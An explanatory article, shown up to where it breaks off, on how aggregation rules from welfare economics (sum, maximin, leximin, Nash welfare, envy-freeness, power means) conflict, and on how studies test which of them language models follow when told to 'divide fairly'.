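# How AI Systems Interpret Instructions to Be Fair or Promote Welfare When Aggregation Rules Conflict

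## What an instruction to be fair leaves undecided

Researchers and companies are trying out large language models (LLMs) in decisions that affect several people, from medical triage to choosing a restaurant for a group. The instructions are often short, such as "divide this fairly," "serve the common good," or "do what is best for everyone." None of these phrases specifies how large a gain to one person has to be before it justifies a loss to another. Welfare economics, which evaluates how outcomes distribute well-being, offers several precise rules for this, but they often pick different outcomes, so a model's choice will often agree with some rules and conflict with others.

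### Three goods and two people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) constructed a small problem to make the main criteria conflict. It involves two people and three indivisible goods. Person 1 values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. Each good can go to either person or to nobody, which makes 27 possible divisions.

A utility is a number that measures how well off a person is under an outcome. Here it is the sum of the values the person puts on the goods they receive. Each person's values for the three goods add up to 100. *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007), a questionnaire study with 267 students at the University of Bonn, used the same method so that the whole set of goods would be worth the same to everyone. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several people's utilities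 into one ranking of outcomes or one choice.

The sum rule selects the outcome with the largest total utility. Because each person's utility is the sum of the values of the goods they receive, this outcome gives each good to whoever values it most. Person 1 gets good 1 (45 against 35) and good 3 (35 against 25), and person 2 gets good 2 (40 against 20). Person 1 ends up with 80 and person 2 with 40, a total of 120. No other division totals more than 110.

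The maximin rule selects the outcome with the highest utility for the worst-off person. Moving good 3 to person 2 leaves person 1 with 45 and raises person 2's utility from 40 to 65, so the lowest utility rises from 40 to 45. It cannot go higher, because person 1 can get above 45 only by taking at least two goods, which leaves person 2 with at most 40.

Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. If two outcomes leave the worst-off person equally well off, leximin compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The three-good problem has no tie, so leximin and maximin both select (45, 65). One of Herreiner and Puppe's problems has a tie between two divisions for three people, (45, 45, 45) and (47, 45, 52), which both have a lowest utility of 45. Leximin selects (47, 45, 52) because its second-lowest utility is 47.

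Nash welfare is the product of people's utilities, so it rewards both a higher total and a more even split. In this example it is higher under the sum rule's division (80 × 40 = 3,200) than under leximin's (45 × 65 = 2,925). *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020) lists the sum, the minimum and the product as "utilitarian", "egalitarian" and "Nash" welfare, and many papers on LLMs use those names.

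Equitability means that everyone's utility is equal, or as nearly equal as the goods allow. If person 1 gets good 3 and person 2 gets good 1, each has a utility of exactly 35, but good 2 must be discarded. Discarding all three goods is also exactly equal, at zero each. If the planner has to hand out every good, the smallest possible gap is 20, and leximin's (45, 65) is one of the two divisions that reach it. The most equal division therefore depends on whether goods may be wasted, which the instruction "divide this fairly" doesn't specify.

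An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The (35, 35) division fails because both people do better under (45, 65). Five of the 27 divisions pass, including the two that give everything to one person, so the criterion rules out little besides waste.

Envy-freeness means that nobody values another person's share above their own. Unlike the sum, maximin and equitability, it never compares one person's utility with another's. All three of the divisions so far violate it. Under (80, 40), for example, person 2 values their own good at 40 and person 1's two goods at 35 + 25 = 60. To avoid envy when all three goods are handed out, each person would need at least half of their own total of 100, and no division achieves this. Discarding good 3 removes the envy, at (45, 40).

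Because such cases are common, researchers often settle for envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). This allows one person to envy another's share if removing a single good from that share would end the envy. If good 1 is removed from person 1's pair, person 2 values what remains at only 25. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, a survey by Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022), explains that when the value of a share is the sum of the values of its goods, an EF1 division always exists, and a division with the largest Nash welfare is always both EF1 and Pareto optimal.

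| Person 1 receives | Person 2 receives | Utilities | Sum | Lowest | Product | Gap | Selected by, or satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | (80, 40) | 120 | 40 | 3,200 | 40 | Sum rule, Nash welfare, EF1, Pareto optimality |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | (45, 65) | 110 | 45 | 2,925 | 20 | Maximin, leximin, EF1, Pareto optimality |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | (35, 35) | 70 | 35 | 1,225 | 0 | Equitability, EF1 |
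| Good 1 | Good 2 | (45, 40) | 85 | 40 | 1,800 | 5 | Envy-freeness, EF1 |

Economists defend each rule by the axioms, or basic requirements, that it satisfies. But the word "fair" does not specify which axioms a model should adopt, and a person could plausibly call any of the four divisions fair.

### Dividing fairly and not discriminating

Much of the writing on fairness in AI is about how systems treat different groups, rather than how to divide resources among people. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) compares how different disciplines use the word "fairness". It distinguishes fair division, which allocates a resource according to people's utilities, from fairness in machine learning, which often compares how a system treats groups such as women and men. Relatedly, US anti-discrimination statutes limit the effect of race, sex, religion, disability and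 similar characteristics on housing, jobs and credit.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, the news site ProPublica objected in 2016 that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. The makers of COMPAS replied that the same score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

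These criteria compare rates between groups. Demographic parity, for instance, requires a system to accept the same fraction of each group. Mulligan and colleagues point out that a system could meet it by accepting 80% of men based on their characteristics and 80% of women by lottery. The criterion doesn't measure how much any one person gains or loses. The three-good problem, by contrast, has utilities but no groups. The experiments on aggregation rules examine fairness in this second sense, as the division of benefits and burdens among people. One decision can raise both issues. A housing office that pays no attention to race still has to decide whether the last flat goes to the family in the worst conditions or to the family that would gain the most from it.

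### Planner and participant

A planner divides things among other people and has no stake in the result, while a participant receives one of the shares. Herreiner and Puppe asked their students to act as an impartial arbiter in eight of ten problems and as one of the people concerned in the other two. Hosseini and Khanna adapted those problems for LLMs, and the model was again mostly the planner. In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), the model is a participant. It plays one of four pirates, holds part of a treasure, and is asked whether its share is acceptable or whether it wants to swap.

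The chooser's role affects what a choice can reveal. A planner who picks (80, 40) over (45, 65) gives some evidence of caring more about the total than about the worst-off person. If person 1 makes the same choice, self-interest explains it just as well, because it raises that person's own utility from 45 to 80. Person 2 also has a self-interested reason to argue for leximin, which would raise their utility by 25 points. Experimental economists often avoid this problem by having disinterested "spectators" make the choice.

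Welfare economists also speak of a social planner, a real or imaginary body that decides how much each person's utility counts. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that the planner can't stay neutral by counting everyone the same. Equal weights give the sum rule, which is itself a position on who should get what. In the three-good problem, the sum rule gives good 3 to person 1 instead of person 2 because person 1 values it 10 points more.

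### Default, stability and execution

Suppose a model is asked, as planner, to divide the three goods fairly and returns (80, 40). Calling the model utilitarian on that basis would conflate three questions that need separate evidence. The first is which rule the model's choices match when the instruction names none (default). The second is whether that match holds under a new wording or a different task (stability). The third is whether the model, given a rule by name, arrives at the outcome that rule selects (execution).

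Even one model's answers can differ sharply between datasets. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked three LLMs to recommend one of five options to two users, focusing on cases in which the sum rule and maximin disagreed. When no rule was named, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched the sum rule in 95.5% of the cases in which it made a recommendation using randomly generated ratings, but in only 55.6% using real film ratings from MovieLens. When told which rule to apply, all three models chose the correct option under both rules in all 250 test cases.

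The fall from 95.5% to 55.6% could reflect differences in the ratings rather than instability. Film ratings use a different scale and come in different combinations, which changes the trade-offs between total and minimum. A model that consistently balanced the two could therefore match the sum rule often in one set and less often in the other. Reruns are clearer evidence of instability because the ratings stay the same. When Du submitted an identical prompt a second time, the chosen option changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and in 20.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

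An instruction to be fair also leaves undecided which questions count as the same task. Han and colleagues found that the models' judgments changed little when siblings or refugees replaced the pirates, but changed a great deal when the question was different. When the prompt gave full information about everyone's share and its value, and asked whether the model's own share was acceptable, the three models whose reasoning they analyzed mostly applied envy-freeness. When asked instead whether they wanted to swap, the same models reasoned mainly about their own payoff, except where the division was already envy-free. Han and colleagues treat these as two different decisions rather than two phrasings of one. That seems right, but a user might regard both as ways of asking whether the split is fair.

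Value-specification fidelity measures execution by how closely a model's choices match the rule or value stated in the instruction. Someone who tells a model to make the worst-off person as well off as possible in the three-good problem can check whether it chooses (45, 65) and count any other choice as an error. "Divide this fairly" can't be scored this way because it states no rule to compare the choice with. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that anyone will like the result. A model that maximizes the total when asked to has followed the instruction even if person 2 feels cheated.

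### Matching a rule and following it

A choice that matches a rule does not establish that the model followed that rule, because several procedures can produce the same outcome. In the three-good problem, a model could reach (80, 40) by maximizing the sum, by maximizing the product, or by giving each good to whoever values it most, without adding anything up. It could also let the two people take turns, a procedure that Amanatidis and colleagues call round-robin. If person 1 goes first, person 1 takes good 1, person 2 takes good 2 and person 1 takes good 3, which gives (80, 40). If person 2 goes first, person 2 takes good 2, person 1 takes good 1 and person 2 takes good 3, which gives (45, 65). A model that merely let people take turns would therefore appear to follow the sum rule or leximin depending on whose name came first in the prompt.

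Hosseini and Khanna found greedy procedures in the explanations that four 2024 models gave for their divisions. These procedures hand out goods one by one to people who value them highly, which often produces an envy-free division or the largest total, but rarely an equal division. An apparent preference for efficiency over equality may therefore be partly a by-product of this shortcut. Newer models may well calculate more carefully, but their choices need the same caution. Du, who tested models current in 2026, therefore labels choices only as "consistent" with a rule.

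Human choices are no easier to interpret. In the simplest of Herreiner and Puppe's problems, 70.4% of the students threw away a low-value good and settled on (49, 48). That division both removes envy and has the smallest gap, and Herreiner and Puppe concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the students had wanted to avoid envy or minimize the gap.

A model's written reasoning can help identify which criterion it used, but it has limits. Hosseini and Khanna found explanations in which models misused the definition of the criterion they invoked. Han and colleagues had a second model label the reasoning behind each answer. By those labels, 37.3% of the answers relied on none of the study's seven formal criteria, mostly because the model had considered only its own payoff.

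A better check is to change the problem so that the candidate procedures give different answers. Listing person 2 first would show whether a model takes turns in the order of the names. To separate the sum from the product, lower person 1's value for good 3 from 35 to 27. Giving good 3 to person 1 still yields the larger total (112 against 110), but giving it to person 2 now yields the larger product (2,925 against 2,880). Tests of whether a model follows a stated rule need the same care. On the original numbers, a model told to maximize Nash welfare would pass by choosing (80, 40) even if it had ignored the instruction and maximized the sum.

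When each person's values for separate goods add up and any good can go to anyone, giving each good to whoever values it most always produces the largest total. No problem of this type can therefore distinguish that procedure from the sum rule. Telling them apart would require goods that are worth more together than apart, such as a left shoe and a right shoe.

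## What the axioms of welfare economics settle

A short list of axioms often rules out all but one aggregation rule. The lists differ mostly in which comparisons between people's utilities they assume are meaningful. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) surveys the main theorems. Several have proofs short enough to work through using the three-good problem, where the sum rule selects (80, 40) and maximin selects (45, 65).

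### Rankings without comparisons between people

Suppose a planner knows only how each person ranks the outcomes. Person 1 prefers (80, 40) to (45, 65), person 2 prefers the reverse, and the sizes of the numbers mean nothing. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with only this information, no rule for ranking three or more outcomes can meet four modest-looking conditions. The rule must produce a ranking whatever people's preferences are. Its ranking of two outcomes may depend only on how people rank those two. It must satisfy weak Pareto, ranking one outcome above another if everyone is better off under it. And there may be no dictator, a person whose strict preference always prevails.

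For two people the argument is short, at least in d'Aspremont's version, where only utilities may affect the ranking. Suppose the rule ranks (80, 40) above (45, 65). All the planner knows about this case is that person 1 prefers one outcome and person 2 the other, so the rule must favor person 1 in every other conflict too, which makes person 1 a dictator. If the rule ranks (45, 65) higher instead, person 2 is the dictator. The rule also can't rank the two outcomes as equally good. It would then have to rank (81, 41) and (45, 65) as equally good, because the pattern of preferences is the same. That would make (81, 41) and (80, 40) equally good, although both people are better off under (81, 41).

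Knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help the planner if each person's feelings are measured on a private scale. Amartya Sen extended the impossibility to this case in 1970. The zero and unit of a private scale are arbitrary, so the planner can replace one person's utility u with a + bu, for any a and any positive b, without changing its meaning. Comparing two outcomes involves only two numbers per person. Because a straight line runs through any two points, such a replacement can turn person 1's 80 and 45 into any other two numbers in the same order, so the planner again has only each person's ranking.

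The solution is to allow some comparison between people. The three-good problem includes one implicitly, because each person's values add up to 100. If person 2's values were twice as large, the sum rule would give that person all three goods.

### From 27 divisions to two

The vector u = (u₁, …, uₙ) lists everyone's utilities under one outcome, and v lists their utilities under another. The notation u ≽ v means that u is at least as good as v, u ≻ v means that u is better, and u ~ v means that they are equally good.

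Strong Pareto requires u ≻ v whenever nobody is worse off under u than under v and somebody is better off. It eliminates all but the five Pareto-optimal divisions: (80, 40), (45, 65), (35, 75), (100, 0) and (0, 100).

Anonymity requires that people's identities make no difference, so (35, 75) is exactly as good as (75, 35). This already assumes a comparison between people, since it treats 35 for one person as equivalent to 35 for the other. Together, anonymity and strong Pareto eliminate (35, 75), because it is only as good as (75, 35), and (80, 40) gives both people more than (75, 35) does.

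Under the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, moving a fixed amount of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one must not make the outcome worse if it narrows the gap between them. Moving 40 points turns (100, 0) into (60, 40), which must therefore be at least as good. Strong Pareto ranks (80, 40) above (60, 40), so together the two principles rule out giving everything to one person when (80, 40) is available.

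Only (80, 40) and (45, 65) remain, and these three axioms don't determine which is better. The sum rule and leximin both satisfy all three, but the sum rule ranks (80, 40) higher and leximin ranks (45, 65) higher.

### Comparing gains or comparing levels

Suppose the planner can compare gains and losses between people but not levels. The planner can then say that person 1 would gain more than person 2 would lose, but not that person 1 is better off than person 2. The ranking therefore has to stay the same if the planner adds a different constant to each person's utilities, or multiplies everyone's by the same positive number. This requirement is enough to settle the choice of aggregation rule.

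1. Subtract 45 from person 1's utilities and 40 from person 2's. The comparison of (80, 40) with (45, 65) becomes a comparison of (35, 0) with (0, 25).
2. By anonymity, (0, 25) is as good as (25, 0).
3. By strong Pareto, (35, 0) is better than (25, 0), so (80, 40) is better than (45, 65).

None of this depends on the particular numbers. D'Aspremont shows that the sum rule is the only ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity when welfare gains can be compared between people but welfare levels cannot.

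Suppose instead that the planner can tell who is better off than whom, across people and outcomes, but not by how much. Any relabeling of well-being levels that preserves their order, applied to everyone alike, must then leave the ranking of divisions unchanged. Replacing 40, 45, 65 and 80 with 1, 3, 4 and 5 turns the divisions (80, 40) and (45, 65) into (5, 1) and (3, 4). The first division had the larger sum, but now the second does, so the planner cannot rank by sums. Under strong Pareto and anonymity, one position in the order of well-being, such as the worst-off or the best-off, must decide the ranking whenever the divisions differ at that position.

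A further axiom, separability, requires that people who are equally well off under both outcomes make no difference to the ranking. Together with strong Pareto and anonymity, it leaves leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which puts the best-off person first and would give all three goods to one person. To exclude leximax, it is enough to require that the more equal outcome ranks higher in at least one conflict between two people.

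The table shows the two remaining divisions under several changes of scale. Division A starts as (80, 40) and division B as (45, 65).

| Change to the utilities | A and B become | Sum rule | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (80, 40), (45, 65) | A | A | B |
| Multiply everyone's by 10 | (800, 400), (450, 650) | A | A | B |
| Subtract 30 from everyone's | (50, 10), (15, 35) | A | B | B |
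| Add 30 to person 2's | (80, 70), (45, 95) | A | A | A |
| Double person 2's | (80, 80), (45, 130) | B | A | A |
| Relabel 40, 45, 65, 80 as 1, 3, 4, 5 | (5, 1), (3, 4) | B | B | B |

Leximin also has a defense that doesn't depend on information. Hammond equity, which the economist Peter Hammond introduced in the 1970s, applies when two people's interests conflict and no one else is affected. If the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses, but the worse-off person stays behind, the change must not make the outcome worse. In symbols, if vᵢ < uᵢ < uⱼ < vⱼ and nobody else's utility differs, then u ≽ v.

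Hammond equity resembles Pigou–Dalton, but it puts no limit on the loss, while Pigou–Dalton covers only transfers in which one person gains exactly what the other loses. For example, Hammond equity requires (41, 42) to be at least as good as (40, 80), even though moving to (41, 42) takes 38 points from one person and gives the other only one.

Adding strong Pareto and anonymity to Hammond equity gives leximin. In the example, anonymity lets us write the two divisions as (40, 80) and (45, 65), with the worse-off person first. Hammond equity makes a third division, (42, 44), at least as good as (40, 80), and strong Pareto makes (45, 65) better than (42, 44). So (45, 65) is better than (40, 80). The same argument works whenever the lowest utilities differ.

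An axiom about two people, applied repeatedly, can commit anyone who accepts it to sacrificing a crowd for one person. From welfare levels of (10, 100, 100), Hammond equity makes (11, 13, 100) at least as good, and a second application makes (12, 13, 13) at least as good as that. Two people lose 87 points each so that a third can gain two. D'Aspremont proves more generally that a ranking that follows leximin whenever only two people are affected follows it for any number.

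| Axiom | In symbols | Satisfied by | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | uᵢ > vᵢ for all i implies u ≻ v | Sum, Nash, maximin, leximin | Smallest gap |
| Strong Pareto | uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for all i, and uⱼ > vⱼ for some j, implies u ≻ v | Sum, Nash, leximin | Maximin |
| Anonymity | If v is a reordering of u, then u ~ v | Sum, Nash, maximin, leximin | Sums with unequal weights |
| Separability | (x, z) ≽ (y, z) exactly when (x, z′) ≽ (y, z′), where z and z′ belong to unaffected people | Sum, Nash, leximin | Maximin |
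| Pigou–Dalton | If uᵢ = vᵢ − d and uⱼ = vⱼ + d, with 0 < d < vᵢ − vⱼ and others unchanged, then u ≽ v | Nash, maximin, leximin; the sum rule, always with a tie | Leximax |
| Hammond equity | If vᵢ < uᵢ < uⱼ < vⱼ and others are unchanged, then u ≽ v | Maximin, leximin | Sum, Nash |

The entries for Nash welfare assume positive utilities, because one zero makes the product zero. Plain maximin fails strong Pareto because it ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off. It also fails separability, because its ranking can depend on a person whose utility is the same in both outcomes. With a third person at 1, (3, 5, 1) and (4, 4, 1) tie, but with that person at 10, maximin ranks (4, 4, 10) above (3, 5, 10).

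In the information-based derivations, the sum rule and leximin share every axiom except the one about which comparisons are meaningful, so that axiom accounts for the whole difference between them. D'Aspremont calls this consequence of the theorems disturbing. The axiom prevents the planner from using some facts about people's utilities. If the planner can compare both gains and levels, both rules are permitted, along with others. One of these, described by Kevin Roberts, scores an outcome by (1 − α) times the average utility plus α times the lowest, with α between 0 and 1. In the three-good problem, this rule chooses (80, 40) until α passes one half, and then (45, 65).

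Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government*, use the same theory to define what it would mean for an AI policymaker to be aligned with a society. For the case where gains and levels are both comparable, they list only the sum, the minimum and the maximum. Roberts's mixtures also belong on that list unless one imposes separability, which they violate when there are three or more people. Among rules that give equality any weight, only leximin and the sum rule satisfy separability, though other criteria may break the sum rule's ties. The choice between these two moral views then depends on whether one requires continuity, meaning that tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking, because continuity excludes leximin.

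### Ratios and the power mean

If the utilities also have a meaningful zero, such as a poverty line, a planner can compare ratios and judge that one person is twice as well off as another. Only multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number now has to leave the ranking unchanged. For three or more people with positive utilities, strong Pareto, continuity, separability and anonymity then lead to a one-parameter family, the power means:

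M(u; p) = ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p) for p ≠ 0

M(u; 0) = (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

The power mean with exponent p = 1 is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum rule does when the population is fixed. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, which ranks them as Nash welfare does. As p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility, which is the quantity maximin maximizes. Lower exponents give more weight to people who are badly off. Exponents above 1 rank unequal distributions above equal ones with the same total, which violates Pigou–Dalton.

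In the three-good problem the choice moves from (80, 40) to (45, 65) where the two power means are equal, that is, where

80ᵖ + 40ᵖ = 45ᵖ + 65ᵖ.

When p is negative, the outcome with the smaller side is better. At p = −1 the left side is 0.03750 and the right side is 0.03761, so (80, 40) is slightly better. At p = −1.1 they are 0.02535 and 0.02532, so (45, 65) is slightly better. Solving numerically shows that the two sides are equal at p ≈ −1.07.

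| Exponent | Power mean of (80, 40) | Power mean of (45, 65) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum rule) | 60.00 | 55.00 | (80, 40) |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 56.57 | 54.08 | (80, 40) |
| −1 | 53.33 | 53.18 | (80, 40) |
| −1.07 | 53.12 | 53.12 | Practically equal |
| −2 | 50.60 | 52.32 | (45, 65) |
| −∞ (maximin) | 40.00 | 45.00 | (45, 65) |

A single choice therefore bounds the exponent of anyone who ranks outcomes by a power mean. Picking (45, 65) from the 27 divisions implies an exponent below −1.07. Picking (80, 40) implies one between −1.07 and about 1.42, because above 1.42 the power mean is highest when one person gets everything. That range contains both the sum rule and Nash welfare, and narrowing it requires problems with other switching points.

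A second choice can also contradict the first. Suppose a planner picks (80, 40) over (45, 65), and then picks (11, 14) over (30, 10) in another problem. The second choice requires an exponent below about −3.5, so no single exponent fits both. The planner may still have a coherent view. Someone who cares about totals until people become desperately poor might choose this way, and would violate only the requirement that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number doesn't change the choice.

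Other contradictions are harder to excuse. If person 1 values good 3 at only 27, giving it to person 1 yields (72, 40), and the switching point moves to about 0.30. No single exponent fits a planner who picks (45, 65) in the original problem and (72, 40) in the altered one, because the first choice requires an exponent below −1.07 and the second requires one above 0.30. Worse, the choices form a cycle when combined with strong Pareto. The planner ranks (72, 40) above (45, 65) and (45, 65) above (80, 40), but strong Pareto ranks (80, 40) above (72, 40).

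Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, treated this kind of inference as a learning problem. They asked whether one could infer decision-makers' priorities from their choices, such as health officials' decisions to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. The learner is given pairs of outcomes, everyone's utilities under each, and which outcome the decision-maker chose. If the learner knows how much weight each person gets, the number of choices it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If it must also learn the weights, the number of choices grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. When each recorded choice is wrong with probability ρ, the bound on the number of choices needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², or about 2.8 at an error rate of 20%.

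These results assume that the analyst knows the utilities and what level of well-being counts as zero. Subtracting 30 from every utility in the three-good problem changes no one's gains or losses, but it moves the switching point from −1.07 to about 0.10. An exponent estimated from ratings on a one-to-five scale therefore depends on treating zero stars as zero well-being, which few people would defend.

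The Kolm–Pollak family of functions avoids this problem. These functions have the form (1/r) log of the average of e^(ruᵢ), and adding the same constant to everyone's utility doesn't change how they rank outcomes. They approach the average as r approaches zero and maximin as r falls toward minus infinity. In the three-good problem, their ranking switches at r ≈ −0.037. But this threshold depends on the unit of utility instead of the zero, since multiplying every utility by ten divides the threshold by ten.

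Sometimes a planner has only rankings but is willing to guess at the utilities behind them. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) assumes that all voters' utilities are drawn from the same distribution, which supplies the comparisons missing from Arrow's problem. The best voting rule then depends on the exponent. If the planner maximizes the average and utilities are uniformly distributed, the best rule is the Borda count, which awards points in equal steps down each voter's ranking. If the planner maximizes the lowest utility, the best scoring rule is the veto rule, under which each voter in effect votes against one option.

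### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's lottery

The economist John Harsanyi reached the sum rule by another route, through choices under risk. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which a rational person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The aggregation theorem, as Mongin (1994) restates it, needs two assumptions. Each individual and the planner have preferences of this kind. And if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner, a condition called Pareto indifference. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

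W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

A coin toss between (80, 40) and (45, 65) shows why. It gives person 1 an expected utility of 62.5 and person 2 an expected utility of 52.5. By Pareto indifference, the planner's utility W for a lottery can depend only on these expected utilities. Because the planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility, W(62.5, 52.5) must be halfway between W(80, 40) and W(45, 65). The same must hold for every pair of outcomes and every probability, and only a weighted sum satisfies this condition. Maximin fails because it gives the coin toss a value of 52.5, the lower of the two expected utilities, while the halfway point between 40 and 45 is 42.5.

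The theorem doesn't fix the weights. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that the original result allows some people to count for more than others, although Harsanyi believed that a truly impersonal preference would weigh everyone equally. The weights also depend on how each person's utilities are scaled. Doubling person 2's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and halving that person's weight leaves every choice the same. So the weights can't establish who counts for more until someone has justified a common unit for comparing people's utilities. The theorem narrows the form of the rule but doesn't supply that unit.

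AI researchers still rely on the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites it to justify considering only weighted sums when combining people's preferences about how an AI system should behave. The paper also adds optional limits on how much any person or group may be harmed, with protection of the worst-off person as a special case. A developer who adds such a limit is no longer simply maximizing a weighted sum.

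In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the planner should rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and have equal claims to it. Giving it to the first patient yields utilities of (1, 0), and giving it to the second yields (0, 1). With equal weights, Harsanyi's planner is indifferent between these outcomes, and so must be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives both patients a chance.

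Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that the outcomes are incompletely described, because missing out on a kidney in a fair draw differs from being denied it by a planner who never considered you. Once the outcomes include that difference, preferring the coin toss is compatible with expected utility. They can also object that if tossing a coin is always better than simply handing over the kidney, the planner should ignore each result and toss again forever. Diamond's defenders can answer that the second patient has already had a fair chance. But then the history of the decision matters as well as the final utilities, which comes close to conceding the first reply.

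I find the redescription persuasive as a defense of the theorem, but it has a price.

If utilities can include any concern about fairness, then the theorem supports adding up utilities corrected for those concerns rather than the ones given in a problem, and nobody has supplied the corrections.

### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the veil

Harsanyi's second argument for the sum rule is a thought experiment. Someone chooses between societies with an equal chance of being anyone in them, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A chooser who maximizes expected utility therefore maximizes the average utility of everyone in the society. In an example that d'Aspremont recounts, one person mildly prefers fish and another strongly dislikes it, so an impartial chooser would pick the society that eats meat.

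The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the "original position", to reach a different conclusion. Rawls's parties choose principles behind a veil of ignorance that hides their social position, their talents and their idea of a good life, and they have no probabilities to work with. Rawls argued that they would agree on equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and only then the difference principle, which arranges the remaining inequalities to benefit the least advantaged.

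Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that maximin leads to absurd choices when used as a decision rule. Taken literally, it would forbid crossing a road to collect a fortune, since the worst possible result of crossing is worse than the worst result of staying put. Arrow also questioned how Rawls got from the original position to maximin. But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already distinguished maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things", and offered reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. The road-crossing objection therefore weakens one argument for the difference principle more than the principle itself. The case of (12, 13, 13) against (10, 100, 100) challenges the principle more directly, because it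 involves no uncertainty.

The power mean shows how much of the dispute could be about risk. Suppose someone behind the veil has an equal chance of being either person in the three-good problem and treats the utilities as amounts of something valuable, like income. If they are risk-averse enough, they prefer an equal chance of 45 or 65 to an equal chance of 80 or 40. Their preference switches at the same exponent, −1.07, and extreme risk aversion leads to maximin. Harsanyi's framework rules out this reasoning because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities already reflect each person's attitude to risk, so adjusting them for risk aversion would count that attitude twice.

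Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement comes from different ideals rather than a technical dispute about decision theory. On this reading, Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to assign probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity. This fits the texts better than the view that one of them made a mistake about risk.

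Rawls's difference principle applies to an index of "primary goods", such as income, wealth and positions of responsibility. The index is the same for everyone and ignores people's differing capacities for satisfaction. In the three-good problem, by contrast, the utilities come entirely from how much each person values each good. Papers that call the maximin rule "Rawlsian" use the form of the difference principle, but Rawls would not have applied the principle to those utilities.

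### Testing a model with the axioms

The axioms are more useful for ruling out descriptions of a model's behavior than for establishing one. Suppose a model acts as planner and returns (45, 40), discarding good 3, when (45, 65) was available. That choice violates strong Pareto, so the model can't have been applying the sum rule, leximin or Nash welfare correctly. The choice is an error if the instruction was to serve everyone's welfare, but if it was to be fair, the model may have discarded the good to remove envy, as many people do.

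Changes of scale can test more specific claims. Multiplying every utility by ten should not change the choice under any of the main rules, so a reversal is evidence that the model isn't following any of them. The rules give different predictions when 30 points are added to person 2's utility under every outcome. A model that maximizes the sum should still prefer the division that began as (80, 40), while a model that follows maximin should now switch to it and would be inconsistent if it kept its earlier choice. The test also has to specify whether the new numbers describe a real change in person 2's well-being or only a new way of recording it, because a sensible planner would respond only to a real change.

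Repeated choices with different switching points can show whether any single exponent fits a language model's answers, just as they can for a health official's. Since models sometimes change their answer to an identical prompt, one contradictory pair of answers is weak evidence that no single exponent fits. A tester has to check whether contradictions occur more often than random reversals alone would produce.

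None of these tests can determine which rule "fair" means. A model with an exponent of 1 and one with an exponent of −5 can both satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity and separability in every problem and still divide the three goods differently.

Fairness may also depend on facts that utilities leave out. Sen gave an example in which a rich person has a utility of 10 and a poor person 4, and a redistributive tax would change these to 8 and 7. The sum, the product and the minimum all favor the tax. In a second case, a cheerful motorcyclist falls into a ditch, and a miserable pedestrian enjoys the sight so much that their utilities also go from (10, 4) to (8, 7). Any rule based only on utilities must treat the accident and the tax alike. A model that favored the tax but not the accident would fail a consistency test based only on utilities, although most people would probably think it had interpreted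 the instruction correctly.

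## Models of social preference and the human benchmark

The axioms don't settle the choice between (80, 40) and (45, 65), so researchers often turn to what people choose. Economists summarize people's choices with formulas, which researchers now also use to describe language models. The two best-known formulas describe a participant, so deriving a planner's rule from them takes an extra step, and two reasonable ways of doing this can give opposite answers.

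### Envy and guilt

By the late 1990s, experiments had produced a puzzle: people often shared money in two-person bargaining but behaved selfishly in competitive markets. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explained both by assuming that some people are selfish and others also dislike unequal outcomes. If xᵢ is what person i receives and there are n people, the utility of someone with this dislike is

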